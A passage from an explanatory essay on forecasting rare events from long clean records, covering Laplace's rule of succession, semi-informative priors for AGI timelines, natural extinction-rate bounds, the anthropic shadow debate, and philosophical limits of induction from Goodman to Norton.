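|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 1% | 45% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 98.8% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.015% |

A chemist could probably say which row is closest to the truth, but the record can't.

Eighty years without an explosion look like such strong evidence that one is impossible partly because the alternative is so extreme. Under the uniform prior, if an explosion can happen at all, its yearly rate is as likely to be above 50% as below, so 80 clean years would be very unlikely. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general version that allows for milder alternatives. Suppose the owner thinks that, if an explosion is possible, there was a 1% chance of one in the first year. The likelihood ratio then drops from 81 to 1.8, the chance that an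 explosion is impossible rises only from 50% to 64%, and the chance of one in the next ten years is 1.9% instead of 0.13%.

A clean record also can't distinguish between hypotheses that both predict it with certainty. Suppose one hypothesis is that the chemicals can never react, and another is that they will react once their containers corrode, which takes 85 years. Both predict 80 clean years, so the record leaves the odds between them unchanged, and the warehouse owner might do better to inspect the containers. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) discusses this objection to basing induction on probability, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "shattering", and concludes that we need a different way of measuring uncertainty.

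### Cutting years into months

Laplace's rule counts trials, so applying it to a warehouse that has stood for 80 years without an explosion requires choosing how to divide up the time. If a trial is a decade, there have been 8 trials without an explosion, and the chance of an explosion in the next decade is 1/10, or 10%. If a trial is a year, the chance over the same decade is 10/91, or 11.0%, and if a trial is a month, it is 120/1,081, or 11.1%.

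These answers are close because the record is much longer than the forecast period. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives an example with a larger gap. A region has gone ten years without an earthquake, and its architects want to know the chance of one in the next ten. Counting the decade as one trial gives 1/3, or 33%, while counting each year as a trial gives 10/21, or 48%.

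The answers differ because the priors differ. A uniform prior over the rate per decade gives a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first decade. A uniform prior over the rate per year gives a 50% chance in the first year and 91% in the first decade. A forecaster who uses the second prior starts out expecting far more earthquakes, so their forecast is still higher after the same quiet decade.

Sevilla and Erdil replace trials with a constant hazard rate λ, so that the chance of no event during a time t is e^(−λt). They first try a prior proportional to 1/λ, which has the same form whether one measures time in days or centuries. But this prior puts so much weight on tiny rates that, after a record with no events, the forecast is zero again. They therefore add one virtual success. After a clean period of length T, the chance of no event in the next t is then:

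1 / (1 + t/T)

For the warehouse, the chance of no explosion is 1/(1 + 10/80), or 8/9, so the chance of an explosion is 11.1%. The chance of an earthquake is 50%. Laplace's rule approaches the same answers as the trials become shorter.

This makes the choice of units irrelevant, but the virtual success is still an assumption. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short.

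Haldane's rule is much more sensitive than Laplace's to the choice of trial. If we start with even odds that an explosion is possible, the chance of one in the next ten years is 1% if we count decades, 0.13% if we count years and 0.012% if we count months. A uniform prior over the monthly rate implies that an explosion, if possible, would probably happen within a few months, so 960 months without one seem to show that it is impossible. The 82-fold gap between Laplace and Haldane is therefore specific to yearly trials. To avoid this dependence, the forecaster has to say how likely the event would be over a fixed period if it were possible, and keep that probability the same however finely the period is divided.

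### Semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses judgements of this kind to forecast when researchers will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so by 2020 the field had gone 64 years without producing AGI. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also implies that the field's founders should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

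Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first trial succeeds. If this is 1/N and there is one virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2.

The forecaster also chooses a *start date*, before which failures say little about the chance of success later on. Suppose the warehouse changed the way it stores its chemicals 40 years ago. The owner could reasonably count all 80 years or only the last 40:

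| First-trial probability (per year) | Chance in the next ten years, counting 80 clean years | Counting 40 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 11% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.92% | 0.95% |

The start date matters a lot in the first row and hardly at all in the last, because someone who already thinks an event is very unlikely learns little from another year without it. For the same reason, such years barely change their estimate of the chance that the event is impossible. If that chance starts at 10%, 80 years without the event raise it to only 12% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, but to 90% with the uniform prior.

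The next choice is what counts as a *trial*. It might be a delivery of chemicals instead of a year. If the owner expects as many deliveries in the next ten years as in the past 80, the time-invariant rule gives a 50% chance of an explosion instead of 11%. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if it is a 1% increase in the total work researchers have done, and 15% if trials depend on the computing power used to develop AI systems. The last two are higher because Davidson expected research and computing power to grow quickly, so the same period would contain more trials.

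Finally, the *number of virtual successes* determines how fast the estimate falls. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100. After 100 failures, the estimate is 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the drop to 1/110 too small and the drop to 1/1,100 too large, and prefers to use between a half and one virtual success.

By that standard, Winkler and colleagues update too fast in one of their examples. An established contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of them. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. They also start from 0.15% for the new agent, but their prior is worth only 0.042 virtual successes, so their estimate falls sevenfold, to 0.022%. Yet the old agent would have had a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

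Davidson uses reference classes to choose the first-trial probability. Eleven ambitious research efforts that succeeded took a median of 75 years, and notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. From these and two other classes, Davidson settles on about 1/300 a year for AGI, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. Over that range, the chance of AGI by 2036 runs from 1.5% to 8.9%. Davidson describes the arguments for these numbers as fairly weak, so the input that matters most still depends on which reference classes one chooses.

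The first-trial probability is mainly a way to state how long one would have expected the project to take. It therefore seems too harsh to call the method useless because research has no clear-cut first trial, as one reader did in a comment on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method. A more serious limitation, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the method ignores evidence about how close researchers are to succeeding.

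### Old objections to the rule of succession

Many objections to Laplace's rule are more than a century old. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the debate back to Laplace's most famous example. Laplace assumed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise tomorrow. Later writers ridiculed this, but many left out his next point, that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons.

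The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan defended the rule in a similar way, calling its probabilities "merely minima" that other knowledge could increase. On this reading, the warehouse has at least an 89% chance of ten more years without an explosion, so the chance of an explosion in that time is at most 11%.

But other knowledge can also push the risk up. Someone who has lived for 80 years has an 80-year record of not dying, and Laplace's rule gives them an 11% chance of dying in the next ten. Even at a constant 5.1% a year, the death rate for Joe Biden at 78, the chance would be 41%. (The survival of humanity as a whole raises further problems.)

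Other critics attacked the uniform prior. It rests on the principle of indifference, by which we treat possibilities as equally likely if we know of no reason to favour one. George Boole and others objected that, as with the cube factory, the answer depends on how we list the possibilities. An explosion has a probability of 1/2 if the list is "explosion" and "no explosion", but 1/3 if it is "explosion", "small fire" and "neither". John Maynard Keynes asked whether people who know no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic a probability of 1/2.

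For a forecast of next year alone, this problem shrinks as the record grows. Under W. E. Johnson's version of the rule for several possible outcomes, the chance of an explosion after 80 years without one is 1/83 if there are three outcomes and 1/82 if there are two.

Boole also questioned whether watching nature is like drawing balls from an urn, as the rule assumes. Johnson and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later replaced the urn with exchangeability, which requires only the judgement that the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their probability. Order does matter for sunrises. As Zabell notes, it is unlikely that the sun will rise tomorrow and then fail to rise the day after, but much less likely that it will fail tomorrow and then rise again. Order also matters for an ageing person's years of life, and it would matter for the warehouse's years if its containers were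 corroding.

De Finetti showed that people who judge a long series of events to be exchangeable will end up expecting roughly the frequency they have observed, almost whatever prior they started with. This explains why learning from experience works for common events. It helps less after 80 years without an event, when everyone agrees that the rate is low but some estimates are still many times higher than others.

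### Is any number better than zero?

Defenders of these rules often argue that even a crude estimate is better than zero. Quigley and colleagues call a zero estimate uninformative for decision makers. Sevilla and Erdil value the virtual success for keeping forecasters from ruling out an event merely because it hasn't happened before.

Whether a crude estimate is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose an explosion would cost the warehouse's owner $100 million, and moving one of the chemicals to another building would remove the risk. An owner who took the zero literally would pay nothing for the move. Over ten years, the expected loss is about $11 million by Laplace's rule and about $134,000 by Haldane's with yearly trials. If the move costs $50,000, it is worth making by either rule, so it doesn't matter which is right. If it costs $2 million, it is worth making by Laplace's rule but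 not by Haldane's, and the owner would do better to pay a chemist to find out whether the two chemicals can react.

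## What does a long record of survival show?

The warehouse's 80 years without an explosion could not rule out a yearly risk of 1%. *Homo sapiens* has a much longer record, having survived for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease. The record covers all natural hazards, including any that nobody has thought of, which would be left out if each hazard were estimated separately and the results added up.

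### The natural extinction rate

If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. At 1 in 100 million per year, it is 99.8%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this lower rate as a baseline and compare higher rates with it. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is a tenth as likely at 1 in 87,000 per year as at the baseline, and a millionth as likely at 1 in 14,000. They have modest confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000 and are almost certain that it is below 1 in 14,000. These bounds correspond to extinction risks of about 0.1% and 0.7% per century.

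A longer record gives a tighter bound:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Rate that makes survival a tenth as likely | Rate that makes it a millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
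| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Choosing a start date means choosing a reference class. The last row, which uses the record of the genus *Homo*, may make our position look safer than it is. The genus survived the extinction of several of its species because others were still alive, but only one is left now.

The figures of a tenth and a millionth are likelihood ratios, so they don't give the probability that the rate is above the bound. A forecaster who started with strong reasons to expect a high rate could still find it plausible after the odds shifted tenfold against it. Only a forecaster with an extraordinary prior would still find it plausible after a millionfold shift.

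### Other species

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the bounds against the fossil record. Estimates for mammals run from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. The highest is about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is well below the bounds from the 200,000-year record but above the bound of 1 in 870,000 from the genus. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossils. If the extinction rate is constant, those lifespans imply a risk of between 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million a year.

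Mass extinctions are rarer still. Palaeontologists count 18 in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions come closest to a counterexample. One estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years, so the 1 in 87,000 bound would be too low if each could wipe out humanity. But people in South Africa thrived both before and after the largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago.

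These comparisons matter because our own record has an obvious weakness, which the records of other mammals mostly lack.

### Only survivors can consult the record

A species that died out after 5,000 years would have left nobody to calculate its extinction rate. If a species needs a long time to develop science, every species that studies its own past will find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world is. In that case, our 200,000 years of survival might be the result of luck.

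To see how much this could matter, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a second event to their model, "observerhood", the point at which a species becomes able to study its own record. They then recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate, given that the species reached observerhood before it died out. They try four assumptions about the timing.

In the first model, observerhood depends on a single chance event, such as a mutation that makes language possible, and the event is equally likely in any year. If it usually happens quickly, the bounds hardly change. If it is extremely slow, the likelihood approaches:

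(1 + μt) × e^(−μt)

The bounds then rise from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. Even if observers would take billions of years to arise on average, the bias stays below a factor of two.

Our long record of survival is still evidence that our world is not very dangerous, because in a very dangerous world the few species that become observers do so early. Suppose becoming observers takes a million years on average, but species typically last 1,000 years. Nearly all species would die out first. The exceptions would become observers after about 1,000 years on average, so they would look back on a short record.

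In the second model, the chance of observerhood rises over time, perhaps because populations grow. In the third, a species has to pass through several steps in order. Both models behave like the first if the rise is gentle or the steps are few. A steep rise or many steps make early observers so unlikely that the bias can be large. For our record to be typical of a world with an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000, the third model needs about 16 steps, and the chance of observerhood within the first 10,000 years has to be less than one in a trillion.

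In the fourth model, the extreme case, observerhood always takes a fixed time τ. The likelihood is then e^(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is 195,000 years, 5,000 years are left, and the bounds weaken to about 1 in 2,200 and 1 in 360. If τ is 200,000 years, the record provides no evidence.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that humans needed a fixed time to develop science. With an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, our survival would have required luck on the order of 1 in 500 million. If we allow that much luck, it seems odd to rule out our ancestors developing science early. Archaeological evidence also shows that modern behaviour emerged at very different times in different places. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only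 about 45,000 years ago.

### The anthropic shadow

The correction for observerhood grew out of a stronger claim in *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which argued that the historical record systematically leads us to underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that could have prevented us from existing. The paper uses "anthropic shadow" to mean the range of disasters that we could not find in our past.

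To put their main example in terms of planets, suppose that 2,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a million years, and that an eruption leaves survivors only 10% of the time. About 1,000 planets have an eruption, and 100 of those still have inhabitants. The other 1,000 have no eruption and stay inhabited. Of the 1,100 inhabited planets, only 100, or 9.1%, have had an eruption. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors see.

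The gap between the true rate of a catastrophe and the rate survivors observe grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If it always kills everyone, survivors never find one in their past, whatever the true rate. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for such events "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They therefore think it should not reassure us about particle accelerators that the Earth and the Moon have survived 4.5 billion years of natural collisions at higher energies.

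The arithmetic is right, but several later writers deny that the conclusion follows. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, points out that survivors have as evidence both the number of eruptions in their past and their own survival. The 5.5 figure is based only on the number of eruptions.

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet find one eruption in the past 11 million years. They want to compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption per million years is 50% with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 11.

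- Their planet had a 0.14% chance of surviving if the higher figure is true, and a 39% chance if the lower one is. Survival favours the lower figure by 281 to 1.
- Among planets that survive, a record of exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely under the higher figure. This is the anthropic shadow.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower figure by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1.

Someone who ignored survival and treated the eruptions like heads in 11 coin tosses would also get 72 to 1. The two effects cancel exactly because, given the number of eruptions, the chance that all of them left survivors depends only on how deadly eruptions are, not on how common they are.

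Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history but whose existence never depended on it. She can treat our survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. We know everything she knows about the Earth, so it would be strange if we had to reach a different conclusion.

The same reasoning applies to the four models. They assume that humans became observers before dying out, and use only the rest of the record as evidence. But becoming observers is also evidence of a low extinction rate, especially if it takes a long time. Once Thomas includes this evidence, the likelihood returns to e^(−μt) times a constant, and the original bounds hold even in the fourth model.

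The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that survival is evidence, using a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player who survives the first round must play again, with either the same gun or the other one. People who plan to keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while people who plan to switch have about a 0.1% chance. Keeping the gun is better because surviving the first round is strong evidence that it is the one that rarely fires.

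*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* uses the Cold War as an example, assuming that a 99% risk of extinction and a 10% risk were equally likely beforehand. Survival had a 1% chance in the first case and 90% in the second, so having survived makes the odds 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Some treat themselves as a random pick from everyone who ever lives, while others also count their existence as evidence for a world with many people. The essay finds that both methods give 90 to 1 here.

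The dispute is not entirely over. Thomas's argument assumes that we should match our expectations to known chances even when those chances affect how many people will exist, and some philosophers reject that assumption. Turchin (2022) still accepts the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*, and estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100. But defending the shadow requires either treating our own existence as guaranteed or comparing ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. The roulette example counts heavily against the first option, and the second depends on an unusually narrow reference class.

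### Risks that have changed

The bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over the record. If the rate has varied, the record limits the average rate over the whole period, and a short dangerous stretch at the end barely affects that average.

Suppose there was no risk of extinction until about 80 years ago, and that nuclear weapons have since created a risk of 1% a year. Averaged over 200,000 years, that is 1 in 250,000 a year, well below the bound of 1 in 87,000. The chance of surviving the whole period would be 45%, so our survival would not be surprising. Only the years since people built nuclear weapons are evidence about the risk from them, and the warehouse's record covers about as many years.

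The Cold War example has the same limitation. Surviving the Cold War is strong evidence against a 99% risk, but it does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk, because survival was likely under either.

Other evidence suggests that the risk of extinction from nuclear war has at times been far above the bounds on natural risk. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction. Using Kennedy's lower figure, the risk of extinction that year would have been about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the 1 in 14,000 bound. Both inputs are guesses, and the 200,000-year record can't be used to correct them.

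Some risks are only partly natural. A disease that would once have died out in one valley can now spread by plane, and a country might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The survival record is still evidence about these risks. A claim that natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction implies that modern conditions have made them at least 14 times as dangerous as the most cautious bound allows, or 870 times as dangerous as the tightest bound allows.

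### Years, lives or inventions

Whether a risk has stayed constant depends on how one measures time. In 2024, two bloggers implicitly disagreed about this. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer objected to people who think that AI will soon transform the world. Humans have existed for about 250,000 years and may last another 50,000, so a life of 100 years covers about 0.033% of that span (deBoer mistakenly wrote 0.33%). deBoer concluded that we should be extremely sceptical of any claim that the most important period of human history falls within our lifetimes.

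*Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (Alexander, 2024) replies that this is right for asteroids, which are as likely to hit in one century as in another, but wrong for events that depend on what people do. The greatest playwright in history could be any of the people who have ever lived, and about 7% of them are alive today. For inventions and the dangers they create, Alexander prefers to measure time by technological and economic progress.

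World output has roughly tripled in deBoer's lifetime. Counting each doubling equally, Alexander estimates that this is about 20% of all economic growth in history. That implies output has grown about 240-fold in total, so the estimate depends on rough guesses about prehistoric economies. deBoer had argued that progress slowed sharply about 50 years ago, but the share is still 15% when Alexander uses a productivity measure that reflects the slowdown.

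Ord, one of the three researchers who derived the extinction bounds, had made a similar argument in a comment on MacAskill (2019), *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* If 2,000 centuries have passed without some pivotal event that can happen only once, Laplace's rule gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance of it happening this century. Measuring time in human lives instead of years raises Ord's estimate to about 1 in 20.

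Alexander admits that 7% is not the chance of a catastrophe in our lifetimes. It describes how surprised we should be to find ourselves among the last people if one happened now. The survival record can at least provide an upper limit. A constant hazard that makes our survival a tenth as likely would have produced an average of 2.3 extinctions over the whole record, since e^(−2.3) is 0.1. A lifetime that covers a share s of the record can therefore have an extinction risk of up to 1 − e^(−2.3s):

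| Hazard is constant per | Share of the record in one lifetime | Upper limit for another such lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Human life | 7% | 15% |
| Doubling of world output | 20% | 37% |

All three limits come from the same record and use the same standard of evidence. None is an estimate of the actual risk, and the last two are too high to be reassuring. Anyone who uses the first row to dismiss a danger from new technology assumes that the danger was just as great in the Stone Age.

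## Why can a correct statistical argument fail to predict?

In *On Induction* (1912), the philosopher Bertrand Russell describes a farmer who feeds a chicken every morning and then one morning wrings its neck. After 100 mornings with food, Laplace's rule gives a 99% chance of food on the next. Both premises are true, because the count is correct and the next morning belongs to the class that was counted.

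The forecasts score well by the usual measure even though they fail on the morning that matters most to the chicken. Someone who gives the chicken a 99% chance of surviving each morning, until it dies on the 101st, has an average squared error of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

A neighbour who doesn't know the farmer's plans could still predict better by counting chickens instead of mornings. Both counts are correct, but only the count of chickens includes deaths. If the last 20 chickens on the farm all died between their 95th and 105th days, the hazard rate on day 101 is high.

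Russell also discusses someone who has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are probably white. He thinks this argument may be perfectly sound even though black swans exist, because improbable things sometimes happen. But a person who also knows that colour varies widely within many animal species has good reason to trust the argument less.

A correct statistical argument can fail to predict because the new case differs from the old ones, the process has changed, or the record is too short to include a rare outcome. Someone may also have chosen the reference class because it gave the answer they wanted.

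### The new case differs from the old ones

In 1936 the American magazine *The Literary Digest* mailed about 10 million mock ballots for the presidential election and got more than 2 million back. Of the people who chose one of the two main candidates, 57% preferred Alf Landon. In the election, Franklin Roosevelt won about 62% of the votes for those two candidates.

In a random sample of that size, chance would rarely move the result by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But the magazine had taken many of its addresses from telephone books and car registrations, which over-represented richer people during the Depression. Landon's supporters were also more likely to reply. The people who replied were therefore not exchangeable with the people who voted. Another 2 million replies of the same kind would have reduced the random error but not the bias.

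The magazine's record was misleading too. Its polls had picked the winner in all four elections from 1920 to 1932, probably because income divided voters less in those years.

### The process changed

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published nearly a century of British data in which wages rose faster when unemployment was low. The United States seemed to follow a similar pattern between 1961 and 1969, when unemployment fell from 6.7% to 3.5% and inflation rose from 1% to 5.5%. Many economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But in 1975 the United States had about 9% inflation and 8.5% unemployment.

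The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why such relationships can break down. Workers who expect stable prices agree to wages on that basis. If prices then rise unexpectedly, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire more people. But if the government keeps inflation high, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and firms no longer have a reason to hire more. The relationship between inflation and unemployment depended on people's expectations, which the policy changed.

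This argument, the Lucas critique, is mainly about choosing policies. Lucas accepted that the economic models of the time could still make good short-term forecasts. His point was that a model's accuracy under one policy, however good, doesn't show what would happen under another. (Economists still disagree about how much of the 1970s this explains, since oil prices also jumped.)

The forecasters helped cause this failure, because governments acted on the statistic. Venn's insurer had a similar problem when customers could see both price tables and choose the cheaper one.

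### The record was too short

From 1954 to 1976 Mexico fixed the peso at 12.5 to the US dollar, and for much of that time Mexican bank deposits paid more interest than American ones. An investor who studied the exchange rate over those 22 years would have found no fall in the peso, so the extra interest would have seemed free of risk. In August 1976 the government let the peso float, and within weeks it lost more than a third of its value against the dollar.

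Economists call this the peso problem. Nothing about the process needs to change for it to arise. Suppose there was a 3% chance each year that the peso would fall by 40%. The expected loss would be 1.2% a year, so an extra 1.2 percentage points of interest would be fair compensation and not free money. Yet there would be a 51% chance of getting through 22 years without a fall. (The real risk probably rose in the years before 1976, when Mexican prices were climbing faster than American ones.)

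The investor could have used the rule of three to see that the record was compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 13%. The interest rates were also evidence of that risk. People who lent in pesos wanted extra interest partly because they thought the peso might fall, and a forecaster who looked only at past exchange rates would have missed this.

### Someone chose the class to fit the conclusion

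In 2000 the sports statistician Steve Hirdt noticed a pattern in American presidential elections. In all 15 elections from 1940 to 1996, the party in power kept the White House if Washington's football team won its last home game before the election, and lost it if the team lost.

If each election had an even chance of fitting the pattern, the probability of 15 matches would be 1 in 32,768. But there are a huge number of sports statistics, and someone who checked 32,768 unrelated patterns would have a 63% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The pattern held again in 2000 but failed in 2004, when Washington lost its last home game before the election and George W. Bush stayed in office.

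A record of 15 out of 15 is much stronger evidence if the forecaster chose the pattern before looking at the results. People can search through reference classes in the same way, often without noticing, and stop when they find one that supports what they already believe.

### Two mechanisms and one record

Suppose a dam has held for 100 years with the water always below a certain mark. The town now wants to fill the reservoir past the mark, and engineers have two hypotheses about the dam:

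- Under hypothesis A, the chance of failure is 0.1% a year at any water level.
- Under hypothesis B, the dam cannot fail while the water is below the mark, but has a 50% chance of failing in any year when the water is above it.

The 100 quiet years had a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, under A and 100% under B. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.1 in favour of B. If B started with a probability of 50%, it now has one of 52.5%, and the chance of failure in the first year above the mark is:

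0.525 × 50% + 0.475 × 0.1% ≈ 26%

If B started at 1%, it is now at 1.1%, and the same calculation gives 0.65%.

| Initial chance of B | Chance of B after 100 quiet years | Failure next year if the water stays below the mark | Failure next year if it goes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.05% | 26% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.09% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.65% |
| 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the water stays where it is, the highest forecast is only about twice the lowest, so people with very different views of the dam can make similar forecasts. If it rises above the mark, the highest forecast is about 260 times the lowest, and almost all of that difference comes from the priors.

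More quiet years below the mark would make the town's plan look more dangerous, because they are more likely under B than under A. After 1,000 of them, the probability of B would rise from 50% to 73%, and the forecast for the first year above the mark would rise from 26% to 37%.

A quiet year above the mark would be far more informative. Each one would favour A by about 2 to 1, so five in a row would favour it by about 32 to 1. But the town would have to risk the dam to get this evidence, and drilling into the foundations first would be wiser.

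The chicken's record has the same weakness. Farmers feed their chickens every morning whether they keep them for eggs or for meat, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is 1 each morning until the last.

### Goodman's new riddle of induction

In the dam example, a forecaster might want to dismiss B because it makes the future so unlike the past. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that it is hard to find a general rule for doing this. In his best-known example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green.

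The first emerald examined after *t* will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. Both hypotheses fit the emeralds examined before *t* equally well, so examining more of them before *t* cannot change the odds between the hypotheses.

The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is defective, because whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words a language treats as basic. Suppose another language has "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, where "bleen" applies to things that are blue and examined before *t* or green and not examined before then. Its speakers would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so their definition of "green" would mention a time.

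Goodman concluded that the form of a hypothesis doesn't show whether its past instances support it. One piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but one man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is. He called regularities that we can extend to new cases "projectible", and thought we pick them out by "entrenchment", or how often people have used the same words in earlier predictions, as they have long done with "green" but never with "grue".

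Entrenchment matches what people do, but it doesn't explain why the habit should work. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that it also fails to solve Goodman's riddle. Entrenchment doesn't help much with the dam either. "Safe below the mark and dangerous above it" has the same form as "grue", but many real things behave this way. Water is solid below 0°C and liquid above it, and a rope holds every load up to the one that breaks it. You have to know something about dams to tell whether they have a similar threshold.

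### Norton's view that facts license inductions

The philosopher John Norton takes this idea further. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Inferring a physical property of all bismuth from some samples is very reliable, but an inference of the same form about wax is not. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element usually have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Norton concludes that "all induction is local," meaning that background facts, rather than a general rule, justify each induction.

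*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* describes such a licence as a reason to believe that the sample represents the wider population, within a reasonable margin of error. This is close to a judgement of exchangeability, but Norton also requires a fact to support it. The *Literary Digest* had no such fact about the people who returned its ballots.

Norton's theory gives a forecaster a specific fact to check, such as whether bismuth is an element, which is much easier than judging how reliable "the next case will be like the others" is in general. Chemists became much better at this kind of inference once they could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, although their logic had not changed. Even a good licence for an inference can have exceptions, since some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points.

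The claim that licenses the inference also has to be true. In 1871 the physicist George Stoney suggested that hydrogen gives off light at a few separate frequencies because its molecules vibrate like violin strings. The real cause is electrons jumping between energy levels. Norton (2021) says in *Author's responses* that an analogy based on a false claim gives no support, whatever the scientist believed at the time.

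One objection to Norton is that he asks for too much, since some inductions seem reasonable even when we don't know any relevant local facts. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* credits this objection to the philosopher Thomas Kelly and defends Norton against a later version. In *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, Bartha agrees that no universal rule works, but argues that Norton's account covers only some analogies and that partly formal criteria also have a role.

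Norton argues that the rule "all observed Fs have been G, so the next F will be G" would nearly always give a false answer if F and G could be anything. The rule looks reliable only because people illustrate it with well-chosen examples. Marie Curie could have described the crystals in her tiny sample of radium chloride as crystals in Paris, crystals at room temperature or crystals she had made. She generalised about their crystal structure because earlier work had shown that samples of a substance usually share it.

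We still need such facts when we use Bayes' rule. As Norton points out, we can't say how much a white swan supports "all swans are white" until we decide how likely a white swan would be if the claim were false. For the dam, the relevant facts are about concrete and rock, and we would have to get them from somewhere other than the 100-year record.

### Yudkowsky's dialogue on the outside view

If a record's value as a guide depends on facts about the process that produced it, the outside view should work better for some problems than for others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argues that it does in *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue between Plato and an invented critic called Phaecrinon.

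Plato begins with an argument from the real Plato's dialogue *Phaedo*. He argues that waking and sleeping come from each other, and that life and death are opposites in the same way, so the living must come from the dead and souls must survive in the underworld. When Phaecrinon objects that dying is very different from falling asleep, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. He compares him to a software manager whose projects run late, but who insists that this one is different and will finish on time.

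Phaecrinon answers that Kahneman's textbook team faced the same kind of task as earlier teams, with the same kinds of delay. Sleep and death, by contrast, may be only superficially alike. Someone could just as well compare life to a candle, which burns out and does not relight the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with cyclical processes, but he cannot show that this comparison is better than the candle.

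Phaecrinon's own view distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | What to use | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
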